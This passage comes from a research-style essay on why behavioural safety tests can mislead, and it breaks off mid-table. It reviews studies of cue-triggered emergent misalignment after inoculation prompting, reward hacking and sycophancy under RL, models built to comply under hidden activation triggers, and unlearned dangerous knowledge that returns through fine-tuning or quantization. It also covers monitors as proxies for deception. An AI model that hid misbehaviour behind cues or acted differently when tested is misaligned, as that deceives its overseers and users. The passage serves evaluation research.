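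A more common version is inoculation prompting. The developer starts every training example with a system prompt that calls for the bad behaviour, then removes the prompt after training. The developer hopes the model will learn to behave badly when told to, without changing how it behaves otherwise. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a system prompt that called the model a malicious, evil assistant. The trained models gave misaligned answers even under harmless system prompts, such as one that described the model as "maximally truth-seeking". The same prompts had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on a version trained on secure code.

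Their most extreme result involves a model trained to take on Hitler's identity. The training data included 90 questions whose answers fit Hitler's biography, all with an unusual formatting instruction. For inoculation, the researchers added a system prompt telling the model to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. They then asked the models for their names, again with the formatting instruction. The table shows how often they answered "Hitler".

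| | No system prompt | Inoculation prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without inoculation | 31% | 0% |
| Trained with inoculation | almost 0% | almost 100% |

Inoculation lowered the rate in the first column and raised it in the second, so a test without a system prompt would favour the inoculated models even though they do worse with the system prompt. Few deployed models would receive that exact prompt, but the inoculated models also often called themselves Hitler under system prompts that told them to be funny when roleplaying, or even told them never to adopt an unexpected character. These results varied greatly between training runs. With the instruction to be funny, some models never gave Hitler's name and others gave it 90% of the time. That instruction also raised the rate in models trained without inoculation, from 31% to 69%, so inoculation can't be the only cause.

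Two changes that make the training more like reinforcement learning weakened the effect. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, again with an inoculation prompt. Under that prompt, the trained model gave misaligned answers to the eight questions 21.6% of the time when another model had written the wrong answers used in training, and 11.6% of the time when GPT-4.1 had written them itself. In a similar experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate was 18.4% after training on answers written without reasoning, and 3.1% after training on answers that included their reasoning.

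### Whether the remedies still help

Dubiński and colleagues emphasise that these remedies can still be worth using. They often remove misconduct that appears without a cue and reduce misconduct that appears with one. GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers in programming-like contexts was 65% after training on insecure code alone and 25% after training on the mix with 90% insecure code. On the standard questions, it fell from 20% to under 0.4%. The remedy removed about 98% of the misaligned answers that the standard test detects, but only about 60% of those in coding contexts. The comparison is rough because the figures come from two studies with different coding cues, but the standard test seems to overstate a real improvement.

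### Which prompts bring the misconduct back

A developer could look for the cues by trying prompts worded like the training data. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, tested this with two Qwen models trained on five kinds of harmful advice, using the same malicious-assistant prompt for inoculation. The smaller model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time without a system prompt and 48.1% with the inoculation prompt.

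The researchers then tried many other system prompts and compared two ways to predict which would bring the misconduct back. One measured how similar a prompt's text was to the inoculation prompt, and the other measured how similar the model's activations under that prompt were to its activations on the training examples. In the smaller model, the rank correlation with the rate of misaligned answers was 0.67 for text similarity and 0.89 for activation similarity. When the trained behaviour was writing in capital letters, the correlation for text similarity was weakly negative (−0.24), while activation similarity reached 0.90. Prompts that look unrelated to a reader can therefore put the model in a similar internal state. But the better predictor requires the original training examples, which an outside tester wouldn't usually have.

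The misconduct can stay hidden even when all the training data are harmful. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, trained three models only on harmful medical advice, always with an instruction to put the answer between two tags. The models gave misaligned answers 12% to 23% of the time with the instruction and 0% to 1% of the time without it. Two rewordings of the instruction still produced rates of 10% and 11% in one model. The separation was weaker for financial advice, where the models gave misaligned answers 6% to 16% of the time without the instruction. The standard questions may therefore miss a problem simply because all the harmful examples shared some feature that the questions lack.

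Newer forms of inoculation can have the same weakness. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes one that relies on a special token. After the model was fine-tuned on risky advice, all three new system prompts raised its rate of misaligned answers, although none contained the token.

### Passing in conversation and failing at tasks

The models in these experiments learned from fixed examples, and the researchers chose the harmful data. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar gap after more realistic training. They started with models that had learned to cheat during reinforcement learning and had become misaligned more generally, then gave these models ordinary safety training, using human preferences on prompts that resembled conversations. Dubiński and colleagues report that misalignment fell to zero on tests that resembled conversations,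 but up to 70% of the earlier misalignment remained on agentic tests, in which a model carries out a task over many steps.

This gap could easily affect a real product, even without an odd formatting instruction. Companies sell the same model for conversation and for agentic work, so a safety test consisting of conversations misses much of how customers use it. MacDiarmid and colleagues also found that inoculation prompting reduced misalignment by 75% to 90% in reinforcement learning. Dubiński and colleagues think it worked better there partly because the models learned from their own answers and wrote out their reasoning.

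One intervention can also have opposite effects on different kinds of misconduct. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven methods that train a model to agree with itself, for example by imitating the answers it is most confident in. They applied them to 108 models with deliberately built-in faults. The most effective methods reduced reward hacking in 80% of runs and emergent misalignment in about 75%. But all seven increased sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) more often than they reduced it. A developer who tested only for emergent misalignment would usually have seen an improvement and missed the change in sycophancy.

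### Benchmark scores before reinforcement learning

Developers might also use safety tests to choose a model that will stay safe during later training. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) tested whether this works. They used GRPO to train 11 chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. A judge model supplied the reward by predicting how satisfied a user would be with each answer. Half the simulated users were "gameable", meaning they gave high ratings to answers that were bad for them, such as encouragement to start smoking. The researchers measured harm by how much more the model encouraged these users than the others.

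There were three environments. In Therapy Talk, the model was a therapy chatbot, and its notes described some patients as easily influenced. In Action Advice, it was a general assistant and had to infer from a user's writing style whether they wanted approval. In Political QA, it could please users by agreeing with their politics. The table shows rank correlations between benchmark scores and harm. Higher scores are meant to indicate a safer model, so a useful benchmark should correlate negatively with harm.

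| Measured before training | Therapy Talk | Action Advice | Political QA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | −0.84 | +0.81 | +0.72 |
| General capability | −0.63 | +0.90 | +0.76 |
| Sycophancy benchmark | +0.31 | −0.87 | −0.57 |
| Discrimination benchmark | −0.64 | +0.57 | +0.65 |
| Jailbreak benchmarks | −0.09 | +0.07 | +0.21 |

Larger models became less harmful than smaller ones in the Therapy Talk environment but more harmful in Action Advice. A developer who concluded from Therapy Talk that larger models are safer would choose the more harmful model for Action Advice. Resistance to jailbreaks barely predicted how harmful a model became in any of the environments.

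With only 11 models, a single unusual one can strongly affect these correlations. Eshuijs and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis for size, capability and sycophancy, leaving out one model at a time and varying which training run represented each model. The correlations for size and capability held up in Therapy Talk and Action Advice, but the one for sycophancy held up only in Action Advice. In Political QA, the researchers advise caution about the size and capability results and consider the sycophancy result unreliable. The ranges they report there after leaving out one model don't include the correlations calculated from all 11, which suggests an error in one of the calculations.

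These checks didn't cover the discrimination benchmark. Its correlation with harm changes sign between environments just as model size's does, so it may predict harm only because larger models score better on it. Size would then be a cause of both the benchmark score and the later harm, and training a model to discriminate less would not necessarily change how it treats gameable users.

Eshuijs and colleagues changed Action Advice step by step to find out why the effect of model size reversed. Describing the assistant as a therapist alone removed the link between size and harm. The correlations approached those in Therapy Talk only after they also added notes about the user's vulnerability and removed the differences in writing style. Larger models seem to respond more to an explicit reason for caution, but they are also better at detecting and exploiting a user's wish for approval.

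Safety training mattered too. In Therapy Talk, two 7-billion-parameter base models became about as harmful as the smallest chat models, while chat models of that size did little harm. But the protection was hard to measure in advance. Testing the Qwen models with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters before training would have shown no difference between them, because all three treated gameable and other users alike. During training, the 4-billion-parameter model became more harmful than the two smallest Qwen models, while the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models remained much safer.

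### The same refusal rate with different vulnerability

Two models can also answer every tested prompt the same way but differ in how easily someone could make them harmful. In *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) built such models from three small chat models. They trained each one to keep refusing harmful requests in normal use but to comply when a particular small vector was added to the activations at a middle layer.

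They then attacked both the original and the modified models. For each prompt, an algorithm searched for a small change to the activations at that layer that would make the model begin its answer with agreement. The algorithm had no access to the vector from training, but its changes could be just as large. In a separate test, the researchers fine-tuned the models on harmful examples and counted the steps until compliance reached 80%.

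| | Gemma 2 2B, original / modified | Llama 3.2 3B, original / modified | Qwen 2.5 3B, original / modified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complied with plain harmful requests | 0% / 0% | 2% / 0% | 13% / 5% |
| Complied when attacked | 3% / 54% | 9% / 86% | 48% / 82% |
| Steps of harmful training to 80% compliance | 10 / 5 | 17 / 5 | 25 / 5 |

Random changes of the same size made the modified models comply with at most 12% of requests, so they weren't simply fragile. A frozen probe for harmful answers also didn't reveal the difference, with an AUROC of about 1.0 on both the original and the modified models. In Qwen, compliance with plain requests fell from 13% to 5%, while compliance under attack rose from 48% to 82%. If safety means resistance to tampering, refusal was an inverted proxy for it here.

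The attack on activations requires access to the model's internals, so it mainly concerns models whose weights are public. But the modified Llama model was also easier to attack through text alone than the original. An automated search for tokens to add to the request succeeded on 13 of 25 harmful requests with the modified model and 4 of 25 with the original.

These models show that such a gap is possible, but not that ordinary training creates one. Jiang and colleagues ran the same tests on four released models with safety training and found no large weakness of this kind. Qwen2.5-7B showed the clearest sign of one, complying with 16 of 60 requests when they pushed its activations in a harmful direction and 8 of 60 when they pushed them in a random direction. A less artificial example of hidden vulnerability is the probe-trained model that became safer while hardly ever refusing, then lost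 nearly all of that safety through harmless fine-tuning.

### What a behavioural test samples

A test gives the rate of misconduct for the prompts it contains. The rate in actual use is a weighted average over every context in which people use the model:

overall rate = sum over contexts of (share of use × rate in that context).

Suppose a tenth of a model's users ask for answers in a coding format, and the model gives misaligned answers 25% of the time in that format and 0.4% of the time elsewhere. The overall rate is 0.1 × 25% + 0.9 × 0.4%, or about 2.9%. That is about seven times the 0.4% rate on the standard questions, none of which use the coding format.

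Collecting more answers to the same questions doesn't show how the model would answer different ones. If none of 800 answers to the eight questions is misaligned, a tester can be 95% confident that the true rate of misaligned answers to those questions is below about 0.4%. If none of 80,000 is misaligned, the limit falls to about 0.004%, but it still applies only to those eight questions, and only if the model behaves the same way outside the test, which a model that recognises tests may not do.

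More varied prompts help, but random variation is an inefficient way to find a rare cue. Suppose one prompt in a thousand contains the cue and the model misbehaves on a quarter of those. Then one random prompt in 4,000 produces a misaligned answer, and a tester needs about 12,000 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A developer who knows the training data contained insecure code can try coding formats first and might find the problem within a few dozen answers. Dubiński and colleagues point out that a tester without this knowledge is unlikely to guess the cue.

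A test also covers only one training run. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned a small Llama model five times on the same harmless data, changing only the random seed, which determines details such as the order of the examples. After four passes through the data, the five resulting models fulfilled between 73% and 82% of 440 harmful requests. Part of this spread comes from randomness in how the model generates answers. A difference of a few points between two training methods therefore means little if researchers ran each method only once.

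The rate also leaves out how harmful the answers are. Fraser and colleagues automatically scored the toxicity of answers that fulfilled requests for hate speech. Fine-tuning made the small Llama model fulfil more harmful requests overall, but the average toxicity of its hate-speech answers hardly changed. In a Mistral model trained on the same data, both average and maximum toxicity rose. For one request that both models fulfilled, the Llama model's answer was essentially harmless and the Mistral model's was highly toxic, but the benchmark counted them equally.

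## Why a failed knowledge test does not show that knowledge is gone

Some behavioural tests measure what a model knows rather than how it behaves. The best-known test of dangerous knowledge is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, which has multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are fairly harmless, but a model that can answer them probably has related knowledge that is dangerous. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. A developer would like to conclude that a model scoring near 25% lacks the knowledge.

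Whether a low score shows that the knowledge is gone depends on how the developer produced it. The developer can filter the relevant text out of the training data, so that the model never learns it, or train on everything and then alter the model to make it forget, which researchers call unlearning. Unlearning may remove the knowledge, or it may only stop the model from using it on the test. This is the same problem as the earlier one with H and E, with knowledge in place of harmful conduct.

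### Telling ignorance from suppression

Further training can help show whether the knowledge is gone or only hidden. Suppose a developer fine-tunes the model on text unrelated to biology. This text can't teach the model virology, so if the model's score on virology questions recovers, the knowledge was probably there all along.

Fine-tuning on biology papers is a harsher test, but its result is harder to interpret because the papers would also teach a model that knew nothing, so the test has to measure how quickly the model learns. *Machine Unlearning* (2024), a survey, describes an index that divides the time the altered model takes to relearn the material by the time a model that never saw it takes to learn it. If the altered model needs 50 steps and the other model needs 1,000, the index is 0.05, and much of the knowledge must have remained. A value near 1 suggests that the knowledge is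 gone. A value far above 1 is also a bad sign, because the developer may have changed the model so much that the changes reveal what they were meant to hide.

### Filtering compared with later removal

*Deep Ignorance* compares the two approaches in models with 6.9 billion parameters, which the researchers trained from scratch. Their strong filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178, or 8% to 9% of all documents. A weaker version used a classifier to restore some of these documents in the last stage of training. For comparison, the researchers applied circuit breaking to a model trained on unfiltered text. Circuit breaking trains small adapters to scramble the activations that dangerous text produces while preserving those for ordinary text.

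Models can answer many questions in the biology part of WMDP correctly without reading them. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% right, and three other models scored 50% to 55% when they saw only the options. The researchers therefore set aside the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly from the options alone. They also used a version that doesn't show the options and compares the probabilities the model gives to each of the four answers separately.

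| Training data | Questions with shortcuts | Remaining questions | No visible options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 73% | 43% | 36% |
| Strong filter | 49% | 35% | 24% |
| Weak filter | 57% | 34% | 27% |

The filtered models score well above chance (25%) on multiple choice, even with the easiest shortcuts removed. Some knowledge may have slipped through the filter, but the scores without visible options suggest that much of the gain comes from test-taking skill. Chance is therefore the wrong baseline for this format. An unlearned model that scores 25% is doing worse than a model that has hardly seen the material, which may be a sign of damage or suppression.

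Before any further training, circuit breaking looked slightly better than filtering on multiple-choice questions and slightly worse when the options weren't shown. The researchers then fine-tuned both kinds of model on Wikipedia text. The filtered models' scores on dangerous biology didn't change, while circuit breaking quickly stopped working. In a harsher test, they fine-tuned the models on 24,453 papers about the dangerous topics. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. In earlier studies, safeguards added after training had consistently failed within several hundred steps.

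The multiple-choice score had therefore inverted as a guide to which method leaves less recoverable knowledge. Circuit breaking looked better by this score, but its effect disappeared after training on harmless text. The gap in scores was small, though, and the version of the test without visible options ranked the methods correctly, so a developer who used both formats would have had some warning.

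Filtering doesn't stop a model from using a fact that someone supplies. The filtered models did well on an "open-book" test, in which each question came with a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking resisted that test, and combining it with filtering gave broader protection, but no model withstood fine-tuning combined with open-book questions. A determined attacker could also train for longer than 10,000 steps. The researchers think good training data would be a bigger obstacle than computing time, since the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make.

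### Twelve unlearning methods and several kinds of test

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope*, compared 12 unlearning methods on the biology part of WMDP, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They sorted the methods into three families. The first pushes the model's output away from what the original model would have written. Its main example is negative preference optimization (NPO), which resembles DPO with only a rejected answer. In the earlier shorthand, it minimises

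−(2/β) × log σ( −β × Δ(y) ),

where y is the text to forget, so the loss falls as that text becomes less likely than it was under the original model. The second family disrupts the activations. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), for example, moves the activations for dangerous text towards a random vector. Circuit breaking also belongs to this family. The third trains the model to decline, with answers such as "I don't know".

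NPO and RMU had almost the same accuracy on WMDP, 28% and 27%, but for different reasons. NPO made all four answer letters about equally unlikely, because the model gave meaningless tokens higher probability. RMU kept the letters likely but changed their ranking. When asked to write an answer to one of the questions, the NPO model repeated a nonsense string and the RMU model wrote an incoherent sentence. NPO also did more damage elsewhere, scoring 46% on a general knowledge test where RMU scored 60%. The WMDP score can't distinguish these models, but this isn't an inversion, because the score doesn't rank them in the wrong order.

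Methods that teach the model to decline looked weak on multiple-choice tests, which score the model's most probable letter even when it would otherwise decline. Some of them did considerably better when the model could write freely. Multiple choice doesn't measure whether the model declines, so a developer who cares about what a chatbot tells its users should give more weight to the written answers.

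Which family did better also depended on the type of further training. Without added protections, methods like NPO generally withstood 100 steps of training on the forgotten material better. But RMU withstood fine-tuning on unrelated tasks better than NPO did, at least on multiple choice. Both tests may be valid, since the first simulates an attacker with dangerous papers and the second simulates a customer adapting the model for ordinary work. The reversal becomes an inversion only if a developer uses one test to predict the result of the other. Fan and colleagues also suspect that methods like NPO resist jailbreaks partly because the damaged models can no longer write well enough to reveal the knowledge they retain.

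Storing the models' numbers at lower precision, which saves memory, gives clearer evidence of suppression because it can't add knowledge. The researchers tested this on models that were supposed to forget the content of some books. The table shows the models' scores on questions about those books and about text they should have remembered.

| | Forgotten books, full precision | Forgotten books, 4-bit | Text to remember, full precision | Text to remember, 4-bit |
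|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 2.1 | 30.3 | 55.3 | 48.8 |
| RMU | 24.4 | 8.2 | 59.6 | 25.8 |

The NPO model seemed to have forgotten the books almost completely, but it answered many of the questions about them after its weights were rounded to 4 bits. The ranking of the two methods also reversed, but this is less informative because RMU's score on the text it was meant to retain fell by more than half. Its lower score on the forgotten books may just reflect a weaker model. On WMDP, rounding hardly changed either model's accuracy.

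### When the test supplies the information

A recovered score is convincing evidence of hidden knowledge only if the testing process didn't teach the model that knowledge. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, argue that many tests fail this requirement. In one of their examples, Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned an RMU model on just five examples from the material it was meant to keep, and its accuracy on WMDP biology rose from 29.9% to 62.4%, close to the original model's 64.4%.

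Feng and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning on some questions can raise a model's scores on others without reviving lost knowledge. They used Phi-1.5, which could not have known anything about the 200 invented authors in the TOFU dataset because it was released before TOFU was created. Yet fine-tuning it on 100 to 500 questions about some of these authors significantly improved its answers to held-out questions. The questions presumably share patterns that help a model guess, so a rise in accuracy after similar training doesn't prove that an unlearned model recovered the facts.

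This objection doesn't fully explain the RMU result, because five examples can't teach a model the answers to hundreds of biology questions. They could, however, restore its ability to exploit shortcuts, and *Deep Ignorance* shows that shortcuts alone can take some models to about 50% on the full test. Part of the recovery may therefore come from regained test-taking skill and the rest from hidden knowledge.

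The objection also applies to prompts. One attack searches for a 100-token prefix that makes an unlearned model answer correctly. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, such a prefix can hold about 1,500 bits (100 × log₂ 32,000). Choosing among four options takes 2 bits, so Feng and colleagues estimate that the answers to 55% of 1,300 questions need about 1,430 bits. The prefix could therefore hold enough information to produce the observed accuracy. But the search used fewer than ten questions, so it is unclear how the answers to the others would have got into it.

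Their experiment on this point is suggestive but not conclusive. They trained a small Llama model on the test answers and found a prefix that worked on it. When they gave the same prefix to the original model, its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. The prefix may have carried information from the trained model, as they conclude, or helped the original model use knowledge and shortcuts it already had.

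A model that never had the knowledge can serve as a control. If the same procedure raises its score as much as the tested model's, the procedure is supplying information or test-taking skill. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* are such a control, and fine-tuning them on Wikipedia text didn't change their scores. The rise in the circuit-broken model's score is therefore good evidence that it had kept the knowledge.

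Feng and colleagues found that the answer format can also change the conclusion. With an attack prefix, accuracy on WMDP biology was 53.9% when they took the model's most probable letter, but 26.3% when they judged the text it wrote. In another test, they searched for short prompts that would make each model give the right answer. NPO made these prompts harder to find than in the original model when the answer was a letter, but tended to make them easier to find when the model had to write the answer out. If developers use letter choices to predict written answers, as they often do with WMDP, this result is an inversion. Otherwise it shows only that the two formats test different abilities.

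### Scoring the metrics on models with a known history

In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) tested 12 of the dozens of proposed unlearning metrics. They trained 30 versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on facts about some of TOFU's invented authors, presented in various formats, and 30 on similar text without those facts. They measured each metric's faithfulness by its AUROC for telling the two groups apart.

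They then measured robustness on roughly 400 unlearned models, leaving out any that had lost more than 20% of their general usefulness or that the metric didn't consider to have forgotten. For relearning, they trained an unlearned model and a model that had never seen the facts on the same forgotten material and compared the changes in the metric:

robustness = change in the model that never saw the facts / change in the unlearned model, with a maximum of 1.

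If the metric rises by 0.2 in the first model and 0.5 in the second, robustness is 0.4, which suggests that the metric had failed to detect knowledge in the unlearned model. A metric also scores lower if its value rises when the researchers store an unlearned model at 4-bit precision. The overall score uses harmonic means, so one poor result lowers it sharply.

| Metric | Faithfulness | Robustness to relearning | Robustness to 4-bit storage | Overall |
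|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorization | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| Word overlap with the right answer (ROUGE) | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| Membership inference from the loss | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.66 |

Extraction strength, which measures how little of an answer the model needs to be shown before it completes the rest word for word, did best overall. The truth ratio, which compares the probabilities of right and wrong answers, was the most faithful but held up poorly under relearning. Membership inference uses the model's predictions to infer whether a text was in its training data. It separated the 60 original models almost as well as the truth ratio did, but its results on unlearned models often changed when the researchers rounded the models' numbers. A developer who had validated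 it only on models trained with and without the facts would have trusted it too much after unlearning.

More forgetting isn't always better. A model that had never seen the facts scored 0.31 on a combined scale where higher means less memorised, and 1.00 on privacy. The GradDiff method scored 0.97 on the combined scale but only 0.003 on privacy. If a model assigns a text an unnaturally low probability, an observer can infer that someone tried to remove it. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), a benchmark for models that also process images, therefore gives full marks for a membership inference AUROC of 0.5 and none for 0 or 1.

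Even a faithful metric measures forgetting only on the text it is applied to. *The Erasure Illusion* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested seven metrics on both the text a model was meant to forget and related text generated from what the model could learn from the original. The two results differed noticeably in 61.1% of cases, and the related text usually seemed less forgotten. For example, a model might score as having forgotten a novel but not fan fiction based on it. This gap, which resembles conditional misalignment, is a failure if the developer wanted to remove the whole subject, but it may be acceptable if the aim was to delete one text.

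### Metrics that rank the same methods differently

Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026), in *Metric Unreliability in Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, measured how often unlearning metrics agree. They made 36 unlearned versions of the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5-7B, one for each combination of four unlearning methods, three datasets and three random seeds. They also trained a reference model without the data to be forgotten. The table gives each method's overall rank on three of the five metrics, where 1 is best.

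| Method | Fewest forgotten questions answered | Membership inference | Activations closest to the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Random labels | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Fine-tuning on retained data | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| SalUn | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Kendall's τ summarises the agreement between two rankings. It looks at every pair of methods and counts whether the two metrics put them in the same order:

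τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs.

Four methods form six pairs. Membership inference and activation distance rank two of these pairs in the same order and four in the opposite order, so Kendall's τ is (2 − 4)/6, or −0.33. τ would be 1 if the rankings were identical, −1 if they were fully reversed, and about 0 if they were unrelated.

Averaged over the datasets and seeds, the metrics formed two clusters. Accuracy on forgotten questions, accuracy on retained questions and membership inference agreed with each other (τ from 0.56 to 0.85). The two metrics that compare a model with the reference, one through its activations and the other through its output probabilities, also agreed with each other (τ = 0.44). Between the clusters, τ ranged from −0.26 to +0.07, closer to no relation than to a full reversal.

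The clusters are also less certain than they look. On two of the three datasets, accuracy was almost 0 or exactly 1 for forgotten and retained questions alike, so there was little variation to rank. The third dataset still showed the split, with a τ of −0.22 between accuracy on forgotten questions and activation distance. But the pattern depends on how the results are averaged. Applying the formula to the overall ranks in the table gives +0.33 for that pair, and it gives −0.33 between accuracy on forgotten questions and membership inference, two measures that are supposed to agree.

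A negative τ between two metrics isn't in itself an inversion, because neither metric is the safety property. A model can give none of the answers it was meant to forget and still have activations unlike the reference model's, in which case both metrics would be accurate.

A later version of the study came closer to showing an inversion. Khan and colleagues made 234 unlearned models from three vision-language models and measured how far each one's accuracy on forgotten and retained questions was from the reference model's. The reference models answered 77% to 85% of the forgotten questions correctly because they could work out many answers from other knowledge. An unlearned model that scores far below this does worse than a model that merely lacks the forgotten knowledge.

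For LLaVA, the researchers ranked six methods by accuracy on forgotten questions and by distance from a reference model that had never learned the material. The two rankings agreed well on both datasets at a low learning rate (τ of 0.87 and 0.96) but reversed at a learning rate ten times as high (−1.00 and −0.87). At the higher rate, the method that seemed to forget most was the furthest from the reference. Accuracy on forgotten questions is then an inverted metric if the goal is to behave like the reference, as in a request to delete personal data. If the goal is only to keep dangerous answers from users, a badly damaged model may still be safe, though not very useful. Some of the reversal is built in, because the distance measure includes accuracy on forgotten questions.

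Moderate unlearning could also hide knowledge. Of the 170 unlearned models that kept reasonable general accuracy, 132 had scores closer to the reference model's than the original model did, but 159 had activations further from it. In another experiment, the researchers first taught LLaVA the answers with the options in several different orders, so that it learned the content and not just the right letter. After unlearning, they rearranged the options in the science questions that the models now got wrong. The unlearned models answered 25% of these questions correctly in every new order, compared with 6% for the reference model. On the other dataset, the figures were 9% and 7%, so there was little sign of hidden knowledge there.

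## How to validate a proxy across interventions

A developer who wants to use one proxy on models changed in several ways has to treat each intervention as a single observation. The developer needs to know whether the change in the proxy predicts the change in the safety property, and ten thousand answers from one changed model provide only one such pair of changes. Medical statisticians validate surrogate endpoints this way, with each clinical trial as one observation. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) applies their method to products built on language models, where each new prompt or model swap counts as a trial. The paper is about predicting users' behaviour from automated tests, but the same statistics apply to safety.

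The developer lists the interventions and measures the proxy and the safety property separately on models changed by each one. The developer then estimates how changes in the proxy relate to changes in the safety property, and tests that estimate on an intervention that was not used to make it.

### Listing the interventions

The list should cover every intervention for which the developer will use the proxy, such as LoRA fine-tuning on customers' data or GRPO with a KL penalty. The developer should also sort the interventions into classes before looking at any results, because pooling classes can create a correlation that doesn't exist within any of them. Schultzberg constructs two classes in which changes in the test score are unrelated to changes in the outcome. When the classes are pooled, the correlation is 0.9, because the average changes in both the score and the outcome are higher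 in one class than in the other. Similarly, if a developer pooled harmless fine-tunes with models whose refusals someone had deliberately removed, the proxy might separate the two groups well but still be useless for comparing one harmless fine-tune with another.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a public list of this kind for medicine, the *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval*, with columns for the disease, the patients, the surrogate, the type of approval and the drug's mechanism. For gout, it lists uric acid in the blood as a surrogate for three types of drug. The FDA decides case by case whether to accept a surrogate, and warns developers that a surrogate accepted for one programme may not suit another in a different clinical setting. It updates the table every six months and leaves out surrogates that led to an early approval if later trials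 failed to confirm the benefit.

The FDA accepts bone density as a surrogate in men with osteoporosis, but only after a drug has proved effective against spinal fractures in postmenopausal women. An AI developer could likewise rely on a probe for a new model only after fully auditing the same training method on a similar model.

However, the link to a mechanism is often loose. The table marks blood pressure and most cancer endpoints as "mechanism agnostic", meaning that trials of drugs with many different mechanisms can use them. For LDL cholesterol, it lists the mechanism as "lipid-lowering", which describes both torcetrapib and statins. An equally broad label for AI, such as "fine-tuning", would group together methods with opposite effects.

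The table also doesn't give the evidence for each surrogate, which a researcher named Wallach criticised in an article on the medical news site MDedge. The Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope* cites reviews that found insufficient evidence linking many supposedly validated surrogates to patients' outcomes. A table of AI safety proxies would need an evidence column listing the training methods on which somebody had measured both the proxy and the property it stands for.

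### Measuring the safety property independently

The developer then applies each intervention and measures the safety property without using the proxy. Several training runs per intervention are preferable because results can vary with the random seed. If an automated judge does the measuring, it has to be equally accurate on the original and the changed model. Otherwise the measured change can have the wrong sign.

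Schultzberg gives an example. A judge recognises 90% of good answers and 95% of bad ones, and a change to the system raises the true share of good answers from 63% to 65%. The judge should report an increase of 1.7 points. But suppose it recognises only 87% of the good answers from the changed system, perhaps because their style is unfamiliar. It then reports a decrease:

(0.87 × 65% + 0.05 × 35%) − (0.90 × 63% + 0.05 × 37%) = 58.30% − 58.55% = −0.25 points.

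Judging more answers would only make this wrong result more precise. People have to label a sample of answers from both systems to find the error.

### Why a correlation among patients is not enough

In the medical method, each trial becomes a point on a graph. Its horizontal position is the treatment's effect on the surrogate, and its vertical position is the treatment's effect on the outcome. Trial-level R² measures how closely the points follow a straight line:

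R² = (covariance of the two effects)² / (variance of the first × variance of the second).

If R² is 1, the effect on the surrogate determines the effect on the outcome exactly. If it is 0, a straight line fitted to the surrogate's effects predicts the outcome effects no better than guessing their average every time.

The breast cancer example shows how much the correlation between treatment effects across trials can differ from the correlation among patients. Patients whose tumours disappeared before surgery did much better than the others. But across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, Buyse and colleagues report a trial-level R² of only 0.03 (95% confidence interval 0 to 0.25) between effects on tumour disappearance and effects on survival without relapse or other events. By contrast, in eight trials of another kind of breast cancer treatment, the R² between effects on disease-free survival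 and effects on overall survival was 0.85 (interval 0.67 to 1).

Differences between patients, such as how aggressive their cancer is, can make a surrogate correlate with an outcome even if the drug's effects on the two are unrelated. Comparing randomly assigned groups removes most of this variation, so what remains is mainly due to the drug. A probe's AUROC within one model resembles the correlation among patients, because it compares answers that differ in topic and wording but come from the same weights.

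Schultzberg proves that neither kind of validity implies the other. Suppose every drug affects survival only through a surrogate, but a higher surrogate helps patients on half of the drugs and harms patients on the rest. Within each trial, the surrogate accounts for the drug's whole effect on survival, yet you can't tell from a drug's effect on the surrogate whether the drug saves lives. Trial protocols should therefore give evidence of both kinds of validity, according to the guideline *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*. For trial-level evidence, *End Point Surrogacy in First-Line Chronic Lymphocytic Leukemia* reports the thresholds used by IQWiG, a German health institute. IQWiG counts a correlation of at least 0.85 (R² of about 0.72) between treatment effects on the surrogate and on the final outcome as strong, and one of 0.7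 or less (R² of about 0.49) as weak.

### An example with five training methods

Suppose a developer uses a monitor's flag rate as a proxy for how often a model deceives. A careful audit finds that the original model deceives in 15% of its answers. The developer applies five training methods to it and measures the changes in both rates in percentage points. The prediction for each of the first four methods comes from a line fitted to the other three, and the prediction for GRPO, the fifth method, comes from a line fitted to all four.

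| Training method | Change in flag rate | Change in deception | Predicted change in deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on honest answers | −4 | −3 | −2.7 |
| DPO preferring honest answers | −8 | −5 | −6.0 |
| SFT on answers corrected by experts | −12 | −9 | −8.0 |
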